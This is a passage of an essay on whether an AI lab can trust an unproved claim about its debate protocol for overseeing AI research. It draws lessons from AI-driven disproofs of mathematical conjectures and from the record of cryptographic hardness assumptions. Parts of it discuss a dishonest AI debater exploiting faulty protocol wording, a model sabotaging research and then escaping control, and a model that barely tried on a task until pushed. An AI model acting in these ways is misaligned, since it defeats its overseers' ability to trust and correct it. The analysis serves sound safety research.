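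The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a sequence of increasingly elaborate number systems. Each contains many numbers of absolute value 1, and adding any of these to a point moves it exactly one unit. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Their version gives sets of *n* points with at least *n*<sup>1 + *ε*</sup> unit distances, where *ε* is about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. Because *ε* is so small, these sets overtake the grid only when the number of digits in *n* is itself a number with more than 10<sup>36</sup> digits. Mathematicians substantially improved on the model's result within weeks, but nobody could have guessed the original result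 by experimenting with small sets of points.

OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory involved, to check the proof, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Victor Wang, another of the nine, suspects that a longer argument would have been harder to verify, because people would have been less willing to spend time on the details.

There is fairly good evidence that experts believed the conjecture, although they described their beliefs after it was disproved and none of them gave a probability. Noga Alon calls it "the common belief". Timothy Gowers writes that he had thought it quite unlikely to be false and that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Part of his reason was that the conjecture implies a related one about distances, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had almost completely proved. Support from a confirmed consequence was misleading in this case. Quanta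 Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* also reports that mathematicians generally thought the conjecture was correct.

Eighty years without a counterexample was weaker evidence for the conjecture than it seemed, because hardly anyone had looked for one. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, thinks most people who worked on this one tried to prove it. Jacob Tsimerman did briefly look for a counterexample and got nowhere. Will Sawin explains that the search was discouraging because the most natural way to generalise Erdős's grid uses one fixed number system. Every such system gives back Erdős's own bound, so nothing suggests trying a sequence of them. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the right group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for it as they spent studying the AI's solution. The past searches therefore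 had a low chance of success, and their failure should have raised anyone's credence in the conjecture only a little.

One idea can also overturn several beliefs at once. Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom and three others soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, that any set of numbers must produce many different sums or many different products. Their counterexample is a set of real numbers, and the conjecture remains open for whole numbers. A forecaster confident of both conjectures would have made two errors with the same cause.

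### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn *n* complex numbers into *n* others by polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes space, so it can be reversed within a small enough region around each point. The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller stated in its general form in 1939, was that another polynomial map must then reverse it everywhere.

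On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, posted a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5:

$$\begin{aligned}F(x,y,z)=\big(&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\ &y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\ &2x-3x^2y-x^3z\big).\end{aligned}$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to the point (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone who knows some calculus can check both facts by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed them with the proof-checker Isabelle on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). They also proved that the conjecture fails in every higher dimension, where one can apply the same map to three coordinates and leave the others unchanged. The conjecture is still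 open in two dimensions, though computations have confirmed it there for polynomials of degree up to 100, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

A rough count makes a map like Alpöge's look almost impossible. For formulas of degree seven, more than a thousand coefficients of the determinant might have to cancel, and the formulas have only a few hundred coefficients to adjust. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) largely explains how such a map can exist. A linear polynomial multiplied by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. But if the linear polynomial shares no root with the quadratic, a small change to the cubic cannot mix up their roots, so the multiplication is locally reversible.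 Alpöge's map is this multiplication, restricted to a well-chosen three-dimensional set. Like the estimate for sums of cubes, the rough count leaves out the algebraic structure that determines the answer.

We have much weaker evidence of what mathematicians believed about the Jacobian conjecture than about unit distances. Monash Lens mentions flawed proofs by two well-known mathematicians, Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, who presumably thought the conjecture true. It also quotes a 2017 comment on a mathematics forum that, for all anyone knew, "some smart undergraduate" could write down a counterexample. Cook, in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, reports that opinion was divided, but his source was Claude, which denied in the same answer that a counterexample existed. Someone who had given the conjecture a 60% chance of being true would have had no reason to think themselves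 badly calibrated when it was disproved.

### Why checked cases mislead

The classic examples of a misleading pattern come from number theory. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every *n* from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers up to *n* have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This first fails at *n* = 906,150,257. The Mertens conjecture, from 1897, is about a running total over the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Numbers with a repeated prime factor leave the total unchanged. Each of the others adds 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number. The conjecture was that the total stays between −√*n* and √*n* for every *n* above 1. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985 without finding a specific number at which it fails.

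More examples come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), whose contributors have recorded thousands of conjectures. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave language models 492 of these, already translated into Lean, and asked for a machine-checked proof or disproof of each. Some of the disproofs use counterexamples that casual checking would not find.

| Conjecture | Where it fails |
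|---|---|
| Pólya, 1919 | First at 906,150,257 |
| Mertens, 1897 | Nowhere up to 10<sup>16</sup>, but somewhere below about *e*<sup>1.59 × 10<sup>40</sup></sup> |
| Zhi-Wei Sun, 2013: the numbers 2<sup>*k*</sup> − *k*, with *k* less than twice (the *n*th prime minus 1), leave every possible remainder when divided by *n* | At *n* = 550,172 |
| Zhi-Wei Sun, 2016: a list of all the numbers that are a sum of four squares of a certain kind in only one way | At 69,383, which is missing from the list |

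Pólya's and Mertens's conjectures are better evidence against relying on checked cases than against relying on experts. In 1942 Albert Ingham showed that either conjecture would imply surprising relations among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. A random model also predicts that Mertens's conjecture fails, because the running total of *n* coin tosses repeatedly exceeds √*n* as *n* grows. So mathematicians had good reasons to doubt both conjectures long before anyone refuted them, even though every checked case supported them.

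### Conjectures that held, and attempts to count

Many well-known conjectures turned out to be true. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, and the Riemann hypothesis, which most mathematicians believed, was proved in November 2026. Litt mentions two conjectures with short, clever proofs, the finite-field Kakeya conjecture and the sensitivity conjecture. Bespoke Labs' *ConjectureBench* includes the cycle double cover conjecture, a 1970s claim about networks that GPT-5.6 proved in 2026.

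For someone who thinks that mathematicians' near-certain beliefs are wrong either 1% or 10% of the time, it takes about 24 such successes to cancel one reversal. A reversal favours the higher rate by 10 to 1, while each success favours the lower rate by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. A list of 24 famous conjectures that turned out true would be easy to write from memory, but it would not be a fair sample, and nobody recorded how strongly experts believed each one.

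Willems reports in *Erdős problems in the AI era* that by 17 October 2026 people had resolved 576 of the 1,221 problems on Bloom's website, proving 336, disproving 139 and settling the other 101 in some other way. So 29% of the listed statements that were either proved or disproved were false. This figure doesn't measure how often experts were wrong, because Erdős posed many of his problems as open questions, and the list does not record how confident anyone was of the answers.

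Solved problems are also not a random sample of all problems, because people and AI systems solve the ones they can. Quanta Magazine notes that language models have done best in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where most of Erdős's problems lie. Counterexamples tend to come first, because a single object can refute a general claim, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* cites the mathematician Andrew Blumberg's view that finding one counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a much smaller achievement than a proof would have been. In Adamczewski's results, the five conjectures that cost the most to settle, at $86 to $130 each, were all proved.

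Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) dealt with part of the problem in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* by drawing 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers. They gave each one to a GPT model and passed any it could not resolve to a stronger setup, for up to three attempts in all. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Counterexamples made up 60% of the answers on the first attempt but only 35% on the third, so counting only the easiest results would have exaggerated how many of the conjectures are false. After all three attempts, 75 conjectures remain unresolved, so even if every proposed answer is right, the share of false conjectures in the sample could be anything from 35% to 72.5%.

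Not every proposed answer is right, however. Jenne and colleagues had a fresh copy of the model that produced each answer check it, rather than an expert, and 84% of the answers were accepted. Many of the counterexamples also seem to exploit careless wording in the conjectures. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a network with a single point. The proposers probably never meant to include such cases.

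Machine checking does not remove this difficulty, because it checks the formal statement and not what the proposer meant. Adamczewski (2026), in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, told OEIS contributors that models had settled 160 of the 492 conjectures. One contributor then pointed out a false "disproof" whose Lean statement mixed up two sequences. Another "disproof" used zero as a counterexample to a claim about positive integers. A mistranslation can also make a conjecture trivial to prove. In one case the task was to show that two sequences match, but the Lean version defined the second as a copy of the first. Adamczewski advises scepticism about any result that cost less than $5, since a badly translated conjecture is often easy to settle.

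### How well language models judge open problems

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a model's confidence on unsolved mathematics. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it judged it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state its probability of success for each. The model then spent nearly three weeks trying to settle them. Eight of the conjectures already had answers, though the model had listed five of those as open, and another five were not stated clearly or correctly, which left 87.

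On average, the model gave itself a 62% chance of settling each of the 87, which implies about 54 successes. It settled nine.

| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

One way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better. The model scored 0.351, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25 and answering 10% every time about 0.09. But the model's ranking of the problems was useful. In about 71% of pairs of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, it had given the settled one the higher probability.

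These probabilities were about whether the model would find an answer. A model can be badly wrong about that and still judge well whether a conjecture is true. There seems to be no comparable study of how well the credences of models or mathematicians track truth. But Khaitan and colleagues found that the model was overconfident because it repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. It did this with the conjecture it rated at 90%, where it got stuck on an unproved inequality. If the laboratory uses a predictor to estimate the truth of a claim from a proof sketch, the predictor could make the same mistake. The study also has only one forecast of 90% or more, so the laboratory can't use it to correct a stated 99%. Its nine successes were not independent, because one method settled three linked problems and another settled two.

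A better test is now possible because AI is settling conjectures quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* mentions that OpenAI released more than 700 proofs in October 2026. A tester could take statements settled after a predictor's training ended, negate half of them, and ask the predictor for its credences without web search. If it gave 99% to 100 of the statements and was right about all of them, the upper bound on its error rate would be 3%, which is useful but still too high to support 99%.

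### Claims about debate

A good record on Erdős's problems might not carry over to oversight schemes, and research on oversight has too few settled claims for a test of its own. If theorists had settled ten claims about debate that they had believed at 99%, and all ten were true, the upper bound on their error rate would still be 26%. The real record already includes a failure, the false theorem in the early preprint on prover-estimator debate.

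The laboratory's claim is also new, and few people have tried to refute it. In that respect it is more like the conjectures that Jenne and colleagues sampled than like the Riemann hypothesis, which has remained unrefuted after more than 150 years of attention. Many of the counterexamples to the sampled conjectures only exposed bad wording, which a mathematician can often repair by adding a condition. The laboratory should take such counterexamples more seriously than a mathematician would, because a dishonest debater can exploit the gap if the debate rules follow the faulty wording.

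The laboratory can at least make up for the lack of attention by paying for attempts at refutation, which had a median cost of under $2 in the random sample. To estimate how likely the searchers are to find a flaw, the staff could secretly mix in false claims about debate whose flaws they already know. The share of these that the searchers refute is an estimate of their chance of finding a real flaw, but it may be too high, because flaws the staff can think of may be easier to find. If the searchers refute 90% of the planted claims but would find a real flaw only half the time, a fruitless search should raise a credence of 90% to about 95%, not the 99% that the refutation rate would imply.

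## What cryptography shows about unproved assumptions

Online banking, private messaging and software updates already depend on mathematical claims that nobody has proved. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key by exchanging messages that anyone on the network can read. They use public-key encryption, which works only if some calculations are easy to do and very hard to undo. In RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977, the easy calculation is multiplying two large primes and the hard one is recovering them from their product. The claim that no efficient method can recover them is a hardness assumption. Cryptographers have relied on such assumptions for about fifty years while constantly trying to refute them, so their experience is the closest the laboratory has to a precedent.

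### What a security proof proves

Most security proofs in cryptography are conditional theorems called reductions. A reduction shows that anyone who could break a system could also solve some well-known problem, so the system is secure if that problem is hard.

Michael Rabin published a simple example in 1979. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and keeps only the remainder after dividing by *N*, the product of two secret primes. An eavesdropper has to find a square root of that remainder. Suppose *N* is 77 and an attacker has a program that finds such roots. She picks 9, whose square leaves a remainder of 4, and runs the program on 4. The possible answers are 2, 9, 68 and 75, and the program receives only the 4, so its answer can't depend on which of these she picked. If it returns 2, she subtracts it from 9 and gets 7, a factor of 77. If it returns 75, the difference is 66, which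 shares the factor 11 with 77. The other two answers don't reveal a factor, but she can try again with a new number, and ten tries give her a factor with 99.9% probability.

Reading messages encrypted with Rabin's scheme is therefore at least as hard as factoring *N*. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and in 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. For RSA, nobody has proved even that reading messages is as hard as factoring, so there may be a way to read them without factoring.

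A reduction can also be too weak to justify the key sizes that people use. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), a podcast interview, Peikert explains this for lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Most of the new "post-quantum" systems, designed to resist quantum computers, depend on the difficulty of finding short distances in such grids. Their reductions are unusually good, because they show that any method for breaking randomly chosen keys could be used to solve even the hardest cases of a lattice problem. But the key may need ten times as many dimensions as the problem. If the problem takes 2<sup>0.7*n*</sup> steps in *n* dimensions, the reduction guarantees only that breaking a key with 1,000 dimensions is about as hard as solving the problem in 100, which takes about 2<sup>70</sup> steps. A well-funded attacker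 could manage that. Designers therefore base key sizes on the best known attacks, though the reduction still makes a fundamental flaw less likely.

### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

The most famous unproved claim in computer science is that P ≠ NP, which means that a computer can quickly check solutions to some problems that it cannot quickly solve. A computer can quickly check whether a guessed key is right, so if P = NP, there is also an efficient way to find the key. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that the practical danger would depend on how efficient the method is. A method that took *n*<sup>100</sup> steps to find a key of *n* bits would be too slow to threaten anyone.

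William Gasarch has polled theorists three times on whether P = NP. In 2002, 61 of 100 respondents thought that P ≠ NP, nine thought that P = NP, and most of the others gave no opinion. The share who believed P ≠ NP rose to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, when it was 99% among the respondents Gasarch counted as experts. The 99% doesn't measure how confident the experts were, since all of them would have answered that P ≠ NP even if each had a credence of only 80%.

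A proof may be a long way off. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a June post on the blog Computational Complexity, argues that nobody has a viable approach and that neither people nor machines will find a proof in the author's lifetime. The post also argues that the Millennium Prize problems, which include P versus NP, are far harder than anything AI had solved by then. AI has since helped to solve two of them, on fluid flow and the Riemann hypothesis, so that part of its argument is now much weaker. The lack of a viable approach is still a good reason not to wait for a proof.

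Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not prove that encryption is secure, because it would show only that some cases of some problems are hard. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, all consistent with what theorists have proved. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) uses these worlds to explain what is at stake.

| World | What is true in it | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
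| Algorithmica | P = NP | None that relies on hard problems |
| Heuristica | Hard cases exist, but people would almost never come across one | None that relies on hard problems |
| Pessiland | Typical cases can be hard, but nobody can create a hard case along with its solution | None that relies on hard problems |
| Minicrypt | Some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse | Only between people who already share a key |
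| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | Also between strangers |

A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica. AI Frontiers reports a broad consensus that the real world is Minicrypt or Cryptomania, because there are so many ways to scramble data that it would be surprising if all of them were reversible. Confidence in Cryptomania, where public-key encryption is possible, is weaker because such encryption needs problems with a special structure. People know only a few of these problems, and the structure may also help an attacker. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă* reports that the Fields medallist Peter Scholze told The Times in November 2026 that he estimated breaking public-key cryptography to be no harder mathematically than proving the Riemann hypothesis.

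Theorists also can't easily close the gap by proving that lattice problems are as hard as anything in NP. In August 2026 OpenAI published a proof of this for the problem of finding a lattice point whose distance from a given target is at most *n*<sup>1/400</sup> times the minimum. Peikert says he would have guessed that this result was false. Within days, other people using AI had raised the factor to almost √*n*. But encryption uses lattice problems with factors of about *n* or more, and above √*n* there are strong reasons to think that such problems are *not* as hard as anything in NP. The theorem makes the assumption behind lattice encryption somewhat more plausible without proving it.

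### The proved alternative

One form of encryption has a full proof of security. In the one-time pad, the sender and receiver share a string of random bits as long as the message. The sender adds each bit of this key to the matching bit of the message, counting 1 + 1 as 0, and the receiver adds the key again to undo the change. Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949. For any intercepted text *c* and any message *m* of the same length, exactly one key turns *m* into *c*, and all keys are equally likely. So seeing *c* does not change the probability of any message:

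$$\Pr(m\mid c)=\Pr(m).$$

An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns only how long the message is, and this is true in all five of Impagliazzo's worlds.

Shannon also proved that no system with this property can use shorter keys. An hour of video could need a gigabyte of key, delivered securely in advance and never used again, whereas the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher for people who already share a key, can protect the same video with 128 bits. The one-time pad has therefore had few users apart from governments and spies. In the 1940s the Soviet Union issued some pages of key twice, and American codebreakers read parts of thousands of messages. This didn't contradict Shannon's theorem, which assumes that nobody uses a key twice.

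AI Frontiers proposes an option between the one-time pad and public-key encryption. People would get keys in physical form, as they now get SIM cards, from intermediaries who would help strangers communicate. This would work in Minicrypt, but the intermediaries could read everything unless several of them had to cooperate to make each key. People can therefore rely on weaker assumptions if they accept higher costs or less privacy, but nearly everyone has chosen public-key encryption, which is cheaper and needs a stronger assumption.

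The laboratory faces a similar choice. The debate protocol of Li and colleagues does not rely on unproved mathematics, but by using it the laboratory would lose every good paper whose argument is too sensitive to error. Experience with the one-time pad suggests that staff under pressure to get results will not accept that loss for long.

### How the assumptions have fared

New cryptographic schemes often fail. NIST, the US standards institute, has run public competitions to choose post-quantum systems since 2016. In 2023 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein found that attackers had broken nearly half of the 69 schemes in the first round of the first competition, including about a third of those NIST had picked for the second round. Nobody recorded how confident the designers were, but anyone who gave each new scheme a 99% chance of being secure was badly overconfident.

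The table shows some of the best-known results since 2022. The largest organisations can carry out an attack that takes 2<sup>80</sup> basic operations, and designers usually aim for schemes that take at least 2<sup>128</sup> to break.

| Target | Cost of attack before | Cost after | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIKE | Thought out of reach | About an hour on a PC | Candidate standard |
| HAWK-256 | 2<sup>64</sup> | 2<sup>38</sup> | Challenge size, not for real use |
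| HAWK-512 | 2<sup>150</sup> | 2<sup>108</sup> | Candidate standard |
| HAWK-1024 | 2<sup>288</sup> | 2<sup>182</sup> | Candidate standard |
| AES-128 with 7 of its 10 rounds | Far out of reach | 200 to 800 times less, still far out of reach | Weakened version for research |
| Forging certain 1024-bit RSA signatures | Not stated | 1,600 times less | Obsolete key size |

SIKE is the clearest case of sudden failure. According to Keyfactor's *Mathematics* (2026), its designers proposed SIKE in 2011, and it had reached the fourth and final round of NIST's competition when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it completely in 2022, without a quantum computer. This surprised most people working on the standards, although some cryptographers had had doubts.

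HAWK, a digital signature system, gave more warning. Its designers proposed it in 2022, basing it on new assumptions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, note that another team had already broken one of these assumptions and that the designers then redefined it. Van Gent and Pulles also proved that anyone who found a certain kind of hidden symmetry could halve HAWK's security, measured in bits. In May 2026, NIST announced in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round* (2026) that HAWK had survived another 18 months of evaluation. But NIST warned of HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions", a phrase that Mattsson and Apon (2026) discuss in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*.

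Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the symmetry. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the researcher guiding the model was not an expert on lattices. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) showed that a single server could recover a key of the challenge size in a few hours. Recovering the larger keys remained infeasible. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security but made HAWK too inefficient to compete. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic's announcement.

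One of them, Léo Ducas, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Someone working without the model's result reached a similar one later that week. Because the attacks were getting closer, HAWK's survival until 2026 was weaker evidence of its security than it seemed. The laboratory should likewise ask how its experts' attempts to refute the claim about debate failed. It should worry more about an attempt that lacked only one lemma than about one that made no progress.

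The AES result is a much smaller advance. The attack works only on a version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> messages that the attacker has chosen. At first Claude barely tried, and reported that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher. It found the improvement only after a researcher told it several times to look for something new. Similarly, if the laboratory's model reports that it cannot refute the claim about debate, it may have tried seriously or may just have repeated the experts' opinion.

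The McEliece system, from 1978, is the oldest public-key system that people still think can resist quantum computers. *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, August 2026) proved that a computer can tell its public keys from random data far faster than anyone had known, though still too slowly to be practical. This doesn't by itself reveal any messages. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) points out that the security proofs for Classic McEliece, the modern version, never assumed that its keys look random. Ghoshal and colleagues also described a way to decrypt messages, but it depends on unproved heuristics, and they couldn't test it end to end. By mid-August, Saarinen had found no convincing evidence for or against it.

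In a later paper, *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece* (2026), Saarinen estimated that recovering a secret key would take between about 2<sup>127</sup> and 2<sup>145</sup> operations, depending on the key size. All of these figures are below the security level the designers claimed. But the estimates assume that one step of the attack works, and they leave out the work of moving data in and out of an enormous memory. So the researchers have proved that the keys are recognisable and given reasons to doubt that the messages are safe, but nobody has shown how to read a message.

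Peikert doubts that the McEliece cryptosystem's 48-year survival was strong evidence of its security. Attackers had broken nearly every variant of it, nobody could explain to his satisfaction why the original was different, and most attempts to break it had used the same general approach. The new idea came from researchers who were trying to build something else. As with the unit distance conjecture, the variety of the attempts mattered more than how long people had been trying.

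Claimed breaks in cryptography also need checking. In August 2026, Simon (2026) described a method in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* that would have let quantum computers break most lattice encryption. Experts soon found errors in the proof, but those errors did not rule out the method itself. Within two weeks, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) proved in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* that the method cannot work, and released Lean code so that others could check. Whether some other method could solve the problem remains open. Keyfactor lists three earlier false alarms, from 2016, 2021 and 2024, and says that experts found the flaw in each within weeks.

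In November Google DeepMind announced two results about RSA with 1024-bit keys, which are already obsolete. The Russian news site iXBT reports in *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) that one result cuts the work needed to forge a signature by a factor of 1,600 if the attacker controls about half of the data the victim signs. The other cuts the average work needed to factor each further key by a factor of 30 when an attacker factors many at once. Neither threatens the 2048-bit keys now in use. At the end of the month, rumours that AI had broken 2048-bit RSA proved unfounded, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*.

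On 30 November, Anthropic announced a quantum method for attacking structured lattices, which have extra regularities that make encryption more efficient. Two main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use these lattices. The method beats earlier ones only for keys far larger than anyone uses. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that using it on real keys would take a number of operations with at least 302 digits. Anthropic said that the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and that three other new papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. A good forecaster should likewise adjust their confidence in response to such news, well before anyone breaks the encryption.

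The published record may be incomplete. On 2 December three US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but did not name the affected systems, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), writes that these discoveries came from OpenAI and Anthropic and are separate from the papers Anthropic released.

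### How cryptographers limit their exposure

Cryptographers expect some of their assumptions to fail, and they have developed several ways to find out early and limit the damage.

One practice in cryptography is to state assumptions so that a false one is easy to refute. In 2003 Moni Naor proposed classifying assumptions by whether someone could publish a challenge that anyone able to refute the assumption could solve, with a solution that is quick to check. "Nobody can factor numbers of this size" passes easily, since anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. In 2016 Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai argued that this is not enough. The assumption "this scheme is secure" is also easy to refute if it is false, but a proof that starts from it adds nothing. They wanted assumptions that are simple and do not mention the scheme they support, so that many researchers have a reason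 to study them. HAWK fell short of this standard because one of its assumptions was made for HAWK and few people had studied it. The designers had to revise that assumption.

Public challenges go further by offering targets of graded difficulty. In 2023 and 2024 the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates offered prizes for breaking McEliece keys of many sizes. By the deadline, the hardest key anyone had broken was rated 83 on the institute's scale. In 2026 Saarinen, with the help of AI, recovered keys rated from 240 to 252 in a few minutes each on a laptop. This does not threaten the standard, because the ratings measure only how much computation a crude search would take, and the attack works only on keys of an unusual shape. But the results let cryptographers measure two years of progress, and anyone can check that a recovered key is correct.

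An unsolved challenge is informative only if people know how hard others have tried to solve it. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that Peikert has asked AI companies to publish their failed attacks as well as their successful ones. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers that includes Peikert, made a similar request and asked the companies to say how much effort they had spent on each system.

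Safety margins protect against gradual improvements in attacks. AES-128 has ten rounds, and the best attacks break only seven. The review group advises users of the new standards to choose the highest security level they can. Ducas admits that HAWK's designers pushed for efficiency and "went one step too far". But a margin is little help against a total break, such as Castryck and Decru's attack, which recovered even the largest proposed SIKE keys in less than a day.

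Cryptographers guard against that risk with hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme has a 5% chance of failing over some period and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. The failures may well be correlated, because one advance in AI could weaken both schemes. Many browsers combine ML-KEM with an older method that a large quantum computer could break, so the hybrid would be no stronger against such a computer than ML-KEM alone. The review group therefore recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and wants NIST to standardise a wider range of designs even if some are less efficient.

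The last resort is to replace the scheme. Engineers try to build "agile" systems in which they can swap one scheme for another without rebuilding everything else, but replacement has still been slow. AI Frontiers cites NIST's estimate that a new algorithm takes 10 to 20 years to come into general use, and Qryptonic (2025), a security company, cites a NIST paper as saying that the move from an older cipher, Triple DES, to AES took 23 years. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* reports that US government agencies have until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum systems.

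Replacing an encryption scheme protects only future messages. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the National Security Agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. If a message has to stay secret for 30 years, the assumption behind its encryption has to hold for 30 years. If the assumption fails after ten, nobody can retrieve the copies that adversaries have already collected.

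### Whether the comparison holds for AI oversight

This history supports people who accept calibrated probability in place of proof. If society had insisted on proof, strangers could not communicate securely on the internet, and fifty years later there would still be no proof in sight. The assumptions that many people had attacked, and that designers had protected with wide margins, have mostly held. Even in 2026, with AI searching for weaknesses, nobody has published a practical attack on full AES, 2048-bit RSA or the lattice standards. The laboratory could copy many of the precautions. For example, its claim requires a critic with about as much computing power as the author, so it could give the critic a hundred times as much as a safety margin. That would help if critics are a little weaker than the experts think, but not if some flaws are impossible to find with any realistic amount of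 computing power.

But the laboratory's claim is much newer. It is closer to HAWK in 2022 than to AES today, and the record of new schemes does not support a credence of 99%.

How long an assumption has been under attack matters less than it used to, because AI can do years of searching in days. AI Frontiers estimates that only a few hundred people work on any one branch of post-quantum cryptography, so even decades of attack may add up to a modest amount of work. The laboratory could pay for a comparable amount of work attacking its own claim. Matching the variety of people and ideas would be harder, and McEliece shows how much that variety matters.

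Setting public targets is also harder for debate, because the laboratory hopes that a critic can find a hidden flaw, whereas cryptographers hope that an attacker can't find a hidden key. In Algorithmica, where encryption fails, a critic could efficiently find any flaw that a person would recognise when shown it. The laboratory's claim fails for questions like the one about the two huge primes only because factoring seems to be hard. Evidence for cryptographers' hardness assumptions is therefore evidence against any version of the claim that covers such questions. Nor can the laboratory support a narrower version by pointing out that those assumptions have held.

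The difference also affects how someone could refute the claim. One recovered key refutes a hardness assumption, and anyone can check the key. To refute the laboratory's claim, someone would need an argument whose flaw no comparable critic can find, and one critic's failure never completely rules out that a better critic would succeed. Outsiders could come closest to a public challenge by writing arguments with a hidden flaw, recording its location in a sealed file, and inviting critics to find it. If good critics kept failing, the laboratory should abandon the claim. If they succeeded, that would be weaker evidence for the claim, because planted flaws may be easier to find than other flaws.

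When encryption fails, leaked secrets cannot be made secret again. But most such losses fall on particular people or organisations, and society can still repair its systems. If the laboratory learns that the claim is false, it can recheck its old papers and withdraw any faulty result that little depends on yet. It has no such remedy if it has used sabotaged research to train a more capable model that then escapes its control. There is no example in cryptography of an assumption whose failure would leave people unable to respond.

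The laboratory can replace a scheme more easily than cryptographers can. Its debates run in one building, so it can stop using a scheme tomorrow, whereas a public-key system has to change on billions of devices. Cryptographers may also have fewer alternatives. The computer scientist Steven Murdoch told The Straits Times that lattice systems have "no obvious replacement", while the laboratory can fall back on the protocol of Li and colleagues, or on slower work by its own staff. But the laboratory would first have to notice the problem, and it may come to depend so heavily on the model's research that it can no longer realistically stop.

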